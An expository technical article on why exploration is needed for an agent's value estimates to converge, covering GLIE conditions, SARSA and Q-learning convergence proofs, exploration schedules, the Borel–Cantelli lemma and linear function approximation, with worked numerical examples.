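# When exploration makes an agent's estimates of untaken actions converge

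## Why estimates of untaken actions can stay wrong

An agent that learns from experience estimates how good its actions are and uses those estimates to choose among them, but it gets experience only from the actions it takes. Exploration means sometimes taking an action for a reason other than its having the highest estimate. Two bodies of theory depend on it. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. Logical induction is a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing time can assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements, which an agent can then use to decide what to do. In both settings, an agent can underestimate a good action forever unless something forces it to try that action.

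### A choice between 5 and 10

Suppose an agent chooses between actions A and B on every round. A always gives a reward of 5 and B always gives 10, but the agent initially estimates 4 for A and 2 for B. On each round it takes the action with the higher estimate, then moves that estimate halfway towards the reward it received.

| Round | Estimate of A | Estimate of B | Action taken | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
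| 1 | 4 | 2 | A | 5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2 | A | 5 |
| 3 | 4.75 | 2 | A | 5 |
| 4 | 4.875 | 2 | A | 5 |
| 100 | almost exactly 5 | 2 | A | 5 |

The estimate of B is still 2 on round one million, because it can change only if the agent takes B and receives a payment. The agent's record looks excellent, since its forecast for the action it takes improves every round and no observation contradicts its forecast for B.

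Unlike an underestimate, an overestimate leads the agent to try the action and correct its estimate. Had the agent started with an estimate of 12 for B, it would have taken B at once, received 10 and cut the estimate to 11, then 10.5, moving closer to 10 each time. An underestimate can also last without doing harm, as it would if B really paid 3 and the agent's estimate were 2. But an agent that never takes B sees the same payments whether B pays 3 or 10, so it cannot tell from its data which is true.

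An estimate can stay wrong even without a bad starting guess. Suppose B gives a reward of 20 or 0 with equal probability, so that it still averages 10, and the agent tries each action once, then always takes the one with the higher average so far. In half of all runs, the first reward from B is 0 and the agent never tries B again. Starting with ten trials of each action helps, but with probability 56/1024, about 5.5 per cent, B gives 20 at most twice in its ten trials and its average falls below 5. With twenty trials of each, the probability of an average below 5 drops to about 0.6 per cent, but no fixed number of trials makes it zero.

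### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

A *state* is the situation in which the agent chooses, and the example has only one. An *action* is an option available in that state, and the *reward* is the number the agent receives after taking an action. A *policy* gives each action a probability in each state, so "always take A" and "toss a coin" are both policies. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) uses the usual formal model, the Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the reward and of the next state.

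Actions often matter for what they lead to as well as for what they pay now, and *discounting* puts the two on one scale. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks a reward that lies t rounds ahead by γ multiplied by itself t times. With γ = 0.9, a payment of 10 on every round for ever is worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 + …, which comes to 100, and a payment of 5 on every round is worth 50. The *action value*, or Q-value, of an action is the expected discounted total from taking it now and acting optimally afterwards:

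Q\*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q\*(s′, b)

Here R is the expected immediate reward, the sum runs over possible next states s′, and the maximum runs over the actions b available in s′. In the example, B's value is 10 + 0.9 × 100 = 100 and A's value is 5 + 0.9 × 100 = 95. Taking A once reduces the agent's return by only 5, since the agent can take B on the next round.

Discounting makes the original problem somewhat worse. Suppose the agent starts with action values of 30 for A and 20 for B, and updates the value of A towards 5 plus 0.9 times the higher of its two current estimates. It always takes A, so its estimate of A settles at 50 (the solution of Q = 5 + 0.9Q) and its estimate of B stays at 20. The error about B now makes the estimate of A wrong too, even though the agent takes A on every round, because the true value of A includes the chance to switch to B later.

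The *greedy action* is the action with the highest current estimate, and a purely greedy agent always takes it. Singh and colleagues point out that such an agent will not in general reach optimal behaviour, because it does not keep exploring indefinitely. But they note that greedy learning had already produced some impressive systems, including the strongest backgammon program of its time and programs for elevator control and space shuttle scheduling. The dice may partly explain the success in backgammon, since they lead the program into positions it would not otherwise reach.

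The simplest remedy is the *epsilon-greedy* rule. The agent picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the greedy one. In the undiscounted example with ε = 0.1, the agent picks at random on a tenth of rounds and chooses B in half of those, so it tries B with probability 0.05 per round. The first trial comes after 20 rounds on average. It raises the estimate of B from 2 to 6, higher than the estimate of A can reach, and from then on B is the greedy action. The agent still takes A on one round in twenty, so it averages 9.75 per round instead of 10.

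### An agent that reasons about its own output

Another kind of agent chooses by reasoning about what its own program will do. The program is deterministic, so "this program outputs B on round n" is a mathematical claim whose truth is determined by the code. The agent can still be unsure of it before the computation has finished. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) compares this to uncertainty about a remote digit of π, which involves no hidden randomness and which more thinking would resolve.

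Suppose an agent assigns probabilities to such sentences. On round n it calculates the expected payoff conditional on "the program outputs A" and the expected payoff conditional on "the program outputs B", and it outputs the action with the higher figure. The probability of receiving 10 conditional on B is the probability that the program outputs B and receives 10, divided by the probability that it outputs B. If the agent is nearly sure that it will output A, both numbers are tiny, perhaps 0.0002 and 0.001. The ratio is then 0.2, and if the only alternative payment is 0, B looks worth 2 and loses to A. If the smaller number were 0.0009 instead, B would look worth 9 and win. A change of 0.0007 in the probability of something the agent does not expect to happen is therefore enough to reverse its decision.

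Where the probabilities come from is the subject of the theory. Garrabrant and colleagues picture them as prices in a market. Each sentence has a share that is worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents stands for a probability of one half. Three parts make the market work:

- A *deductive process* proves theorems slowly, adding a finite number to its list each day. (A day in the market corresponds to a round for the agent.)
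- A *trader* is a strategy that takes in the day and the history of prices and puts out orders to buy and sell. Only *efficiently computable* traders count, meaning those whose computing time grows no faster than some polynomial in the number of the day.
- A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains have none, valuing its shares at each stage in every way that the theorems proved so far leave open.

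A *logical inductor* is a sequence of prices for mathematical statements that no efficiently computable trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can generate one. If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could exploit it by buying one share a day. The trader would risk a limited sum until the proof arrived, then gain 50 cents every day after that. If a fast program can list a sequence of theorems, a logical inductor's prices for them approach one dollar, often long before the proofs arrive. If the digits of π are hard to predict, its price for "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows.

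All this depends on shares eventually paying out differently according to the facts, which doesn't happen for untaken actions. When the program outputs A, the deductive process eventually refutes "the program outputs B". Shares in "outputs B and receives 10" and "outputs B and receives 0" then both become worthless, whatever B would have paid. A rich enough trader can therefore hold down the estimate of B round after round without losing money by it. The agent with a table of estimates never updated its figure for B, whereas here the figure may change every day, but the changes need not bring it closer to the true value.

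### Infinitely often, with probability one, in the limit

In the theorems about both kinds of agent, an event happens *infinitely often* if, after every round, it happens again on some later round. Such an event can still be rare. An agent that tries B only on rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, doubling each time, tries it infinitely often, but only ten times in the first thousand rounds and twenty in the first million. Infinitely many trials matter when rewards are noisy, because the average of independent rewards can be far from the true mean after ten trials but converges to it as the number of trials grows without limit.

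It does so *with probability one*, which is slightly weaker than doing so in every possible run. An epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 could in principle choose A forever. The probability of avoiding B for n rounds is 0.95ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the runs in which the agent never tries B have total probability zero. A result that holds with probability one can fail only on a set of runs whose total probability is zero.

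An *asymptotic guarantee* is a statement about the limit, for example that the estimate of B converges to 10. It doesn't specify a round by which the estimate will be close to 10. An agent that chose A for its first million rounds and only then began to explore could satisfy the same guarantee, because what happens in a finite number of rounds doesn't affect the limit. Similarly, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor would still be one if every price were set to zero on the 23rd day.

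A *finite-time guarantee* gives a bound that holds after a stated number of rounds. In the fixed-payment example with ε = 0.1, the agent will have tried B within 90 rounds with a probability of at least 99 per cent. Calculating that figure requires knowing that the agent tries B with a probability of at least 0.05 in each round and that a single trial is enough. Such knowledge is often missing, and for logical inductors some of it cannot be computed. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their convergence bounds as poor, and they prove that no computable rule can give, for every theorem, a day after which its price will stay within a chosen distance of one dollar.

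An agent therefore has to explore enough to correct its errors but not so much that it acts poorly, and a constant ε meets only the first requirement. At ε = 0.1, the agent in the example loses 0.25 per round even after it has learned everything, or 250,000 over a million rounds. At ε = 0.01, the loss falls to 25,000, but the average wait for the first trial of B rises from 20 rounds to 200. Stopping exploration after a fixed number of trials ends these losses, but when rewards are noisy, the agent may again settle permanently on the wrong action. Singh and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for learning agents in general: if exploration persists, the agent can keep adapting but its actions never become fully optimal, and if exploration decays, its actions can become optimal but it adapts more slowly.

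Exploring only on the doubling rounds largely satisfies both demands. The forced trials would lose the agent at most 100 over the first million rounds, and they would never stop. But they would correct a bad estimate very slowly, since the tenth trial falls on round 512 and the twentieth on round 524,288. Singh and colleagues define a stricter combination, "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration" (GLIE), under which a class of reinforcement learners does converge to optimal behaviour. An agent that relies on a logical inductor needs something more, because any trader can work out which rounds are powers of two, and the prices that guide the agent on all the other rounds can stay as wrong as they were.

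## The exploration condition in reinforcement learning and the proof that it works

Singh and colleagues divide a reinforcement learner into a learning policy, which turns the agent's experience into a choice of action, and an update rule, which turns the same experience into new estimates. GLIE is a condition on the learning policy, and it has two parts:

- *Infinite exploration*: the agent takes each action infinitely often in every state that it visits infinitely often.
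- *Greediness in the limit*: with probability one, the learning policy becomes greedy with respect to the agent's current estimates.

A constant ε provides infinite exploration but not greediness in the limit. An epsilon-greedy agent can have both if its ε shrinks to zero slowly enough. Greediness here means choosing the action the agent estimates to be best, so a designer can build it in without knowing which actions are actually best.

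In their main theorem, Singh and colleagues prove that under a GLIE learning policy and a few further assumptions, the estimates of an update rule called SARSA(0) converge with probability one to the true action values, and the agent's behaviour converges to an optimal policy.

### Two update rules that differ in one term

Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives a reward r, arrives in state s′ and there takes action a′. A step size α between 0 and 1 determines how far the estimate for (s, a) moves. The older rule, Q-learning, is

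Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b)]

where the maximum runs over the actions b available in s′. SARSA(0) is

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

SARSA is named after the items its update uses: state, action, reward, state, action. The zero in SARSA(0) marks the simplest rule in a family, which looks one step ahead.

The rules differ only in the value they give to the next state. For example, in the discounted version of the choice between 5 and 10, with γ = 0.9, an agent might currently estimate A at 80 and B at 90. The agent explores by taking A and receives 5. If it then takes B, both rules move the estimate of A towards 5 + 0.9 × 90 = 86. If it explores again and takes A, Q-learning still moves the estimate towards 86, but SARSA moves it towards 5 + 0.9 × 80 = 77. Q-learning is an *off-policy* rule because it can update on the value of an action that the agent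 did not take, and SARSA is an *on-policy* rule. The two rules are identical for an agent that never explores.

Q-learning estimates what an action is worth to an agent that will act optimally afterwards. The agent's actual behavior affects only which estimates get updated, so the estimates need only infinite visits to every state and action to converge. An agent that chose between A and B by tossing a fair coin every round would learn the correct values of 100 for B and 95 for A. Its average reward would stay at 7.5 per round, because it wouldn't use those values to choose its actions.

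SARSA estimates the value of an action assuming the agent keeps behaving as it does now. If ε stays at 0.1, the agent occasionally chooses A, so its reward averages 9.75 per round, for a discounted total of 97.5. SARSA's estimate of B then converges to 10 + 0.9 × 97.5 = 97.75 and its estimate of A to 92.75. Both are 2.25 below the optimal values of 100 and 95, which SARSA's estimates can reach only if the exploration fades.

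Greedy action selection in the limit is therefore necessary for SARSA's values to converge to the optimal values, and for the agent to behave optimally under either rule. Q-learning's values converge to the optimal values without it, although lecture slides by Poupart (2025) include it in a list of sufficient conditions for that convergence.

### Why the errors shrink to zero

The proof follows the error in each estimate, Δ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Q\*(s, a). Subtracting the true value from both sides of the SARSA update gives

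new Δ(s, a) = (1 − α) Δ(s, a) + α F

so each update mixes the old error with a fresh quantity F, the error in the target that the estimate moves towards. Singh and colleagues split F into the error that Q-learning would have made and a correction:

F = [r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q\*(s, a)] + γ [Q(s′, a′) − max Q(s′, b)]

The Q-learning part of the proof starts from the definition of Q\*(s, a) as the expected value of r + γ max Q\*(s′, b). Subtracting this from the expected target cancels the expected reward and leaves γ times the expected difference between the highest estimate in the next state and the highest true value there. If no estimate in the table is wrong by more than D, those two maxima differ by at most D, so the target is wrong by at most γD on average. With γ = 0.9 and errors of up to 40, the targets are wrong by at most 36 on average. Once every estimate has moved close to its target,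 the same argument lowers the bound to 32.4, and after fifty such reductions it is about 0.2.

Mathematicians call a step that shrinks all distances by a fixed factor a *contraction*. Here the factor is the discount factor, and infinite exploration lets the contraction shrink D toward zero. D is the largest error anywhere in the table, so a single action that the agent stops trying can keep D above zero permanently. Its error also enters the targets of other actions, as happened when a wrong estimate of B distorted the estimate of A.

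Only SARSA has this correction. It is zero when the next action is greedy and negative (or zero, in a tie) when it isn't. Its expected size is at most γ times the probability of a non-greedy action times the widest gap between two estimates in the same state. For the agent with a constant ε of 0.1, this limit is 0.9 × 0.05 × 5 = 0.225. Each round of shrinking now turns a bound of D into 0.9D + 0.225 instead of 0.9D. Over repeated rounds, the bound converges to 0.225 / (1 − 0.9) = 2.25, which equals the shortfall in SARSA's estimates above.

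More generally, a correction of size c leaves a final error of at most c / (1 − γ), so the estimates converge to the truth if c goes to zero. Singh and colleagues give three reasons why it does:

- Under a GLIE policy, the probability of a non-greedy action tends to zero.
- The decision process is finite, so there are only finitely many states in which this has to happen.
- The estimates stay bounded. Without this, the gap between two estimates might grow as fast as the probability of exploring shrinks, and their product might never vanish.

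The proof shows separately that SARSA's estimates stay bounded. It compares SARSA's table of estimates with two others that start out equal to it and update the same states and actions in the same order. One uses the Q-learning rule, and the other uses the same rule with a minimum in place of the maximum. SARSA always uses the estimate of some action in the next state, which can't exceed the highest or fall below the lowest, so its table stays between the other two. Both of those converge and are therefore bounded, so SARSA's table is bounded too.

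This deals with average errors, but any single target is also noisy because the reward and the next state are random. Singh and colleagues handle the noise with a general lemma about recursions of this form. Earlier versions required a strict contraction from the start, but theirs allows an extra term that fades to zero. The lemma implies that all the errors converge to zero with probability one.

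The agent's behaviour then converges to optimal. In the example, the true values are 5 apart, so once both errors are below 2.5, the greedy action is B. Because the policy is greedy in the limit, the probability of choosing B converges to one. This last step also works for Q-learning and any other rule whose estimates stay bounded and converge to the optimal values.

### What each assumption prevents

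The theorem needs more than GLIE. Some of its other assumptions are conditions on the agent and some on the world.

The agent stores its estimates in a lookup table, with a separate number for each pair of state and action. Updating one estimate therefore doesn't change the others, so the proof can treat each error separately.

**Finite decision process.** With finitely many states and actions, an agent can visit every state-action pair infinitely often, and the table of estimates always has a largest error because it has finitely many entries. In an endless corridor, the agent could keep meeting new states and never return to the old ones.

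The decision process must be **communicating**, meaning that every state can be reached from every other. If an agent starts in a room and leaves through a one-way door, it never returns. Infinite exploration then doesn't require it to try any more actions in that room, so its estimates for the room can stay wrong forever even though its policy is GLIE.

When the process does communicate, an agent that tries every action infinitely often in each state it visits infinitely often will visit every state infinitely often, with probability one. Suppose it visited only some of the states infinitely often. In one of them, some action would lead out of the group with positive probability. The agent takes that action infinitely often, so with probability one it leaves the group infinitely often. Since only finitely many states are outside the group, it must visit at least one of them infinitely often,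 which contradicts the supposition.

Nanda and Chen (2025), in *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies*, show that no choice of step size can replace this assumption. They use a simple process with one action per state, a reward of 1 everywhere and a discount factor of zero, so every true value is 1. Even then, if some state cannot be reached from another, there are starting estimates for which the largest error never falls below a fixed positive amount.

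**Step sizes whose sum diverges.** The step sizes for each state-action pair must add up to infinity, or the estimate may not converge to the true value. Suppose B always gives a reward of 10, its estimate starts at 2 and γ is zero. If the agent uses steps of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, the estimate converges to about 5.4, even with infinitely many trials. Because the step size for a pair counts as zero on rounds when the agent doesn't visit it, the sum can diverge only if the agent visits the pair infinitely often.

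Requiring the squares of the step sizes to have a finite sum stops noise from pushing the estimate around forever. Suppose B pays 20 or 0 with equal probability and the agent always moves its estimate halfway towards the latest payment. The estimate is then at least 10 after every payment of 20 and at most 10 after every payment of 0, so it never settles. A step of 1/n on the nth trial meets both conditions and makes the estimate a plain average of the payments.

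**Finite reward variance.** The condition on the squared step sizes controls noise only if the noise has finite variance. If rare rewards were so large that the variance was infinite, they could keep pushing an estimate away from the true value even after the steps had become small.

The discount factor must also be below 1, because the errors contract by that factor. Even with all these assumptions, the theorem guarantees convergence only in the limit.

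### When exploration never fades

If an agent must keep exploring, its best action may differ from the one that would be optimal without exploration. Singh and colleagues give a small example with three states, two actions, l and r, and γ = 0.9. Without exploration, the best action in state y is r, with a value of 75.8 against 74.9 for l. (The published text misprints this comparison and labels both actions r.) But r is a bad choice in another state, z, and an agent that explores will sometimes choose it there. If the agent takes exploratory actions half the time, the best action in y becomes l, with a value of 58.8 against 58.6 for r.

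Q-learning would converge to the values that actions have when the agent doesn't explore, so it would prefer r in y however often the agent blunders in z. SARSA's estimates include the effect of those blunders. The difference of 0.2 is small next to the loss of 17 that exploration causes, though Singh and colleagues note that the difference can be larger in other environments. They study on-policy rules partly because a robot that must keep exploring a dangerous place should learn to avoid the parts where a random action does the most damage.

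They make this precise for *rank-based* policies. Such a policy ranks the actions in a state by their current estimates and picks the highest-ranked action with a fixed probability T(1), the next with probability T(2), and so on. The probabilities never increase down the ranking. With three actions, they might be 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. Epsilon-greedy with a constant ε is also rank-based, because with m actions it gives the top one probability 1 − ε + ε/m and each of the others ε/m.

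Under a rank-based policy, and with the same assumptions about the table, step sizes and rewards, SARSA converges to the unique solution of

Q̄(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Σ T(rank of b) Q̄(s′, b)

where the inner sum runs over the actions b in s′, ranked by Q̄ itself. This is the equation for Q\* with a weighted average in place of the maximum. The proof is also nearly the same. If two tables differ by at most D in every entry, their highest values in a state differ by at most D, and so do their second-highest values and all the rest. A weighted average of these with fixed weights therefore differs by at most D as well, and discounting shrinks the difference to γD. This time no correction is left over, because Q̄ already includes the cost of exploring.

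Singh and colleagues then prove that ranking the actions by Q̄ is optimal for an agent bound to the probabilities T. They treat each ranking as a single action in a new decision process, where the real action is then drawn at random according to T. The optimal ranking gives the highest probability to the action with the highest value, the next highest probability to the action with the next highest value, and so on. A SARSA agent that has converged to Q̄ ranks its actions this way.

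The result requires every rank to have a positive probability, since otherwise the agent might never try some actions. It also doesn't extend to every kind of permanent exploration. A *softmax* policy, also known as Boltzmann exploration, gives each action a probability that grows exponentially with its estimate, so the probabilities depend on the size of the estimates, not only on their order. Singh and colleagues conjecture that the result fails for a softmax policy with a fixed setting, because related algorithms don't have a unique point to converge to.

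They also call their own approach "somewhat self-contradictory". Convergence requires the step sizes to shrink to zero, so in the limit the agent still explores but can no longer learn from what it finds. Suppose the agent estimates B's value by averaging its payments, and B has paid 10 on each of a million trials. If B then stopped paying, the estimate would take another million trials to fall to 5. The agent therefore keeps giving up reward to explore but loses most of the adaptability that is exploration's main benefit. A constant step size would keep the agent responsive, but its estimates would never settle when rewards are noisy.

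### Without a lookup table

A table is impractical when there are too many states to store or visit. The simplest alternative is *linear function approximation*. The designer describes each state-action pair by a list of numbers, called features, and the agent learns one weight for each feature. To estimate a pair's value, the agent multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results. Each update changes weights that many pairs share, so the estimates may not converge to the correct values even if the agent tries every action infinitely often.

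Gordon's *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* proves that the weights of linear SARSA(0) converge to a bounded region with probability one. The proof covers a version in which the agent keeps the same epsilon-greedy policy for a whole episode and changes it only between episodes. While the policy is fixed, the updates pull the weights towards one point, which depends on the policy. A finite decision process has finitely many epsilon-greedy policies for a given ε, so there are finitely many such points, and all of them lie within some bounded region. The weights may keep moving within the region forever, because each change of policy can change the point they are pulled towards. The weights of linear Q-learning, by contrast, can grow without limit under some exploration strategies. Gordon concedes that his bound is too loose to give much reason to think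 that SARSA's estimates are useful.

Researchers call this wandering *chattering*, and Gordon devised an example that shows how it arises. From the starting state, two actions lead to different states, one with a reward of −2 and the other with a reward of −1. The features give each starting action its own weight but make the two later states share one. Since the starting actions give no reward, the agent updates both towards that shared weight and can't learn which is better. With ε = 0.1, the shared weight moves towards −1.95 while the agent favours the worse action and towards −1.05 while it favours the better one. Small fluctuations determine which action looks best, and each switch moves the shared weight again.

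Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2023), in *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation*, study the more usual version of the algorithm, in which the policy changes on every step. Earlier proofs that this version converges to a single point assume that the policy has a small *Lipschitz constant*, which limits how much the probability of an action can change for a given change in the weights. Epsilon-greedy has no such limit, because a tiny change in two nearly equal estimates can change which action the policy favours. A softmax policy has one, but making it small enough for these proofs leaves the agent choosing almost at random.

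Assuming a small Lipschitz constant limits how close to greedy the policy can get. As Nanda and Chen point out, SARSA reaches the optimal values only if its policy can come arbitrarily close to greedy, so finite-time results that make this assumption don't guarantee those values, even when the agent has a lookup table.

Zhang and colleagues allow any Lipschitz constant if the rewards are small enough to compensate. They also modify the algorithm to pull the weights back whenever they leave a large ball around zero. They show that the expected distance between the weights and a particular point eventually falls to within a fixed radius, which can be much smaller than that of the large ball. Their theorem therefore proves convergence to a region rather than to a point. They acknowledge that this region can still be large and that its size does not indicate how well the resulting policy performs.

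With a lookup table, too, their method proves convergence only to a region. They also say that nothing is known about tabular SARSA when the policy doesn't depend on time, but they overlook Singh and colleagues' earlier theorem on rank-based policies, which covers epsilon-greedy with a constant ε.

Zhang and colleagues also ran SARSA on Gordon's example, using a policy that chose at random 10 per cent of the time and by softmax otherwise. The estimates chattered at a softmax temperature of 0.01, where a difference of 0.05 between two estimates gives odds of about 148 to 1 before the random choices are included. The chattering disappeared when they cut all rewards to a tenth. When they multiplied the rewards by four, the estimates chattered but didn't diverge. Each curve comes from a single run, so the results are mainly illustrative.

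It is less clear whether smaller steps can stop the chattering. Zhang and colleagues, following Gordon, hold that shrinking step sizes slow it but don't end it. *Convergent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, a 2025 paper that compares linear SARSA with another method, reports that the chattering stopped altogether after some time in experiments with the same low temperature and slowly decreasing steps. An experiment of finite length can't settle this, because the chattering may only have become too slow to see.

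*Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces the instability of linear Q-learning to a feedback loop. As approximation errors make the weights grow, an ordinary policy becomes greedier and exploits those errors, which makes the weights grow further. A softmax policy with some random choice and an adaptive temperature keeps the weights stable without changing the update rule. The paper derives new convergence results for this setting and argues that they are also relevant to SARSA's chattering. However, according to the survey of earlier results in *Implicit Q-Learning and SARSA* (2026), linear Q-learning under such a policy has been shown to converge only to a bounded set, and linear SARSA has been shown to converge to a single point only when the Lipschitz constant is small enough.

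## How fast exploration may fade in reinforcement learning

A GLIE agent has to explore less and less without ever stopping. Its *exploration schedule* is the rule that sets the probability of exploring on each round or visit, and so determines how quickly exploration fades. One can test a schedule by picking a state and an action and adding up the probabilities that the agent takes that action on its first visit to the state, its second, and so on. With probability one, the agent takes the action infinitely often if the total is infinite, and only finitely often, perhaps never, if the total is finite.

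### The Borel–Cantelli lemma

This test comes from the Borel–Cantelli lemma, which concerns a sequence of events with probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on. Both halves of the lemma have short proofs.

If the probabilities have a finite sum, the probability that at least one event after the nth occurs is at most pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + ⋯, which shrinks to zero as n grows. The probability that infinitely many of the events occur is therefore zero.

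Now suppose that the sum is infinite and the events are independent. The probability that none of the events from n to m occurs is

(1 − pₙ)(1 − pₙ₊₁) … (1 − pₘ)

Since 1 − p is never more than e⁻ᵖ, this product is at most e⁻ˢ, where s is the sum of those probabilities. This bound goes to zero as m grows, so another event follows with probability one, however many have already occurred.

The second half fails without independence. For example, suppose a single number U is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and event n occurs if U is below 1/n. The probabilities 1/n sum to infinity, but U is above zero with probability one, so the events stop once 1/n drops below U.

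A learning agent's choices aren't independent either, because exploring on one visit changes the agent's estimates, which changes its probability of choosing each action on the next visit. Singh and colleagues therefore use an extended version of the lemma, which takes the probability of each event given everything that happened before it. With probability one, infinitely many of the events occur in exactly those runs where these conditional probabilities have an infinite sum. In the example with U, once one event fails to occur, every later event has a conditional probability of zero, so the sum is finite.

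The extension holds because the number of times the agent has taken the action, minus the sum of its probabilities of taking it on each visit so far, behaves like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. The expected change in this difference on each visit is zero, and the actual change is never more than 1 in either direction. With probability one, such a difference either converges to a limit or keeps swinging without bound in both directions. If the sum were infinite but the agent took the action only finitely many times, the difference would fall without bound and never recover. If the sum were finite but the agent took the action infinitely many times, the difference would rise without bound and never come back down. Both cases therefore have probability zero.

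The table applies the test to four schedules in the choice between 5 and 10. The agent is epsilon-greedy and A looks better, so the probability that it picks B is half the probability that it explores.

| Probability of exploring on visit n | Sum over a million visits | Sum over all visits | Chance that the agent never tries B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9/n | 12.95 | infinite | 0 |
| 1/(n ln n), from n = 2 | 3.42 | infinite | 0 |
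| 1/n² | 1.64 | 1.64 | 36% |
| 2⁻ⁿ | 1 | 1 | 58% |

The schedule 1/(n ln n) barely meets the requirement that its sum be infinite. Squaring the number of visits, from a million to a trillion, adds only 0.69 to the sum, and dividing the schedule by ln n once more would make the sum finite.

All four schedules stay positive on every visit and tend to zero, so those two properties can't be enough for infinite exploration, though people often argue as if they were. Painter and Brunskill (2018) give εᵢ = 1/i, where i is the episode number, as an example of a GLIE schedule in their Stanford lecture notes, *Model Free Control*. They infer infinite exploration from the fact that εᵢ is above zero for every i. By the same argument, 2⁻ⁱ would also give infinite exploration, but under that schedule, in more than half of all runs, the agent in the example never tries B.

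### Two schedules that satisfy GLIE

Singh and colleagues derive two schedules that pass the test. Both use a *per-state count* n, the number of times the agent has visited the current state, rather than the number of rounds since it began.

Their epsilon-greedy schedule is ε = c/n, with c between 0 and 1. A random pick selects each of m actions with probability 1/m, so on its nth visit to a state the agent takes any given action with probability at least c/(mn). These lower bounds add up to infinity over all n, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite. The agent therefore takes every action infinitely often in each state that it visits infinitely often. In a communicating process it visits every state infinitely often, so n grows without limit in each state, ε tends to zero and the policy becomes greedy in the limit.

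The limit on c only ensures that ε is a valid probability from the first visit. A larger c with ε capped at 1 would also work, because a finite number of visits can't change whether the sum is infinite.

The schedule allows very little exploration. With c = 0.9 and two actions, the expected number of exploratory tries of each action over a million visits is

0.45 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000,000) = 0.45 × 14.39 ≈ 6.5

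Half of these tries come in the first 750 visits. After that, each tenfold increase in visits adds about one more. In the choice between 5 and 10, this exploration lowers expected total reward by only about 32 over a million rounds. The agent still has a 2.8 per cent chance of not having tried B after a thousand rounds. If rewards are noisy, six or seven tries may be too few.

The other schedule is for Boltzmann exploration, the softmax rule under which

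Pr(a | s) = e^(βQ(s, a)) / Σ e^(βQ(s, b))

where the sum runs over all the actions b. The coefficient β controls how greedy the policy is. At β = 0 the agent chooses uniformly at random, and as β grows it increasingly favours the action with the highest estimate. For the policy to become greedy in the limit, β has to grow to infinity, but it has to do so slowly enough for every action to keep a probability of at least some constant over n.

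Let C be the gap between the highest and lowest estimates in the state. None of the m terms in the denominator is larger than the one for the greedy action, so

Pr(a | s) ≥ (1/m) e^(−β × gap for a) ≥ (1/m) e^(−βC)

Setting β = ln n / C makes the right-hand side 1/(mn), which has an infinite sum over n. Singh and colleagues assume here that rewards have a finite range, which keeps the estimates and therefore C bounded, so β goes to infinity with ln n. The Technion course notes *Efficient Exploration* give a slightly more general version in which C can be any number at least as large as the gap, though C must still stay bounded for the policy to become greedy.

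The division by C is essential. Suppose the agent estimates A at 5 and B at 2 and uses β = ln n. The odds of choosing B over A are then 1 to n³. The probabilities of choosing B have a finite sum, so if the estimates stayed there, the agent would eventually stop trying B. With the division, the odds are 1 to n. When there are only two actions, the division cancels the gap between their estimates, so the agent takes the action with the lower estimate with probability 1/(n + 1).

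With more actions, the Boltzmann schedule explores the promising ones much more than the others. Suppose three actions have estimates of 10, 9 and 0. After a million visits, the odds of choosing the worst action rather than the best are one to a million, but the middle action's odds are n⁻⁰·¹, or about 1 to 4. The agent still chooses the middle action about 20 per cent of the time, although its policy becomes greedy in the limit. An epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.9/n also becomes greedy in the limit, but after a million visits it would choose the middle action only about three times in ten million.

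### Counting visits or counting episodes

Many programs use a *shared clock*, which counts all rounds or episodes instead of visits to each state. With a shared clock, a schedule can fail even when its sum is infinite. Singh and colleagues and the course notes cited in this section don't discuss this failure, but it can be derived from a small example.

An agent starts every episode in state 1, where it can turn back or go on. Turning back gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Going on gives no reward and leads to state 2, where the agent has the same two choices. There, turning back gives a reward of 1, going on gives 10, and either action ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, going on from state 1 is worth 9. In both states, the agent starts with a correct estimate of 1 for turning back and a wrong estimate of 0 for going on.

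If the agent explores by going on from state 1 and then turns back in state 2, its estimate of going on from state 1 rises, but to no more than 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so turning back still looks better. The agent has to go on twice in one episode before it can learn of the reward of 10.

Now let the agent explore with probability εₖ = 1/k in episode k, in whichever state it is. It picks at random between two actions, so it goes on from state 1 with probability 1/(2k), and from state 2, if it gets there, with the same probability. The probability of going on twice is 1/(4k²). Summed over all episodes, this gives

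(1/4)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = π²/24 ≈ 0.41

The agent's chance of ever finding the 10 is therefore at most 41 per cent. Multiplying the probabilities of missing it in each episode gives the exact chance of never finding it, which is 2/π, or about 64 per cent.

Although the sum of 1/k is infinite, this policy isn't GLIE. The agent visits state 2 infinitely often, because the probabilities 1/(2k) have an infinite sum, but it goes on from there only finitely often. While turning back still looks better, the agent reaches state 2 only about seven times on average in a million episodes. By then its probability of exploring there is one in a million, as if it had visited state 2 a million times.

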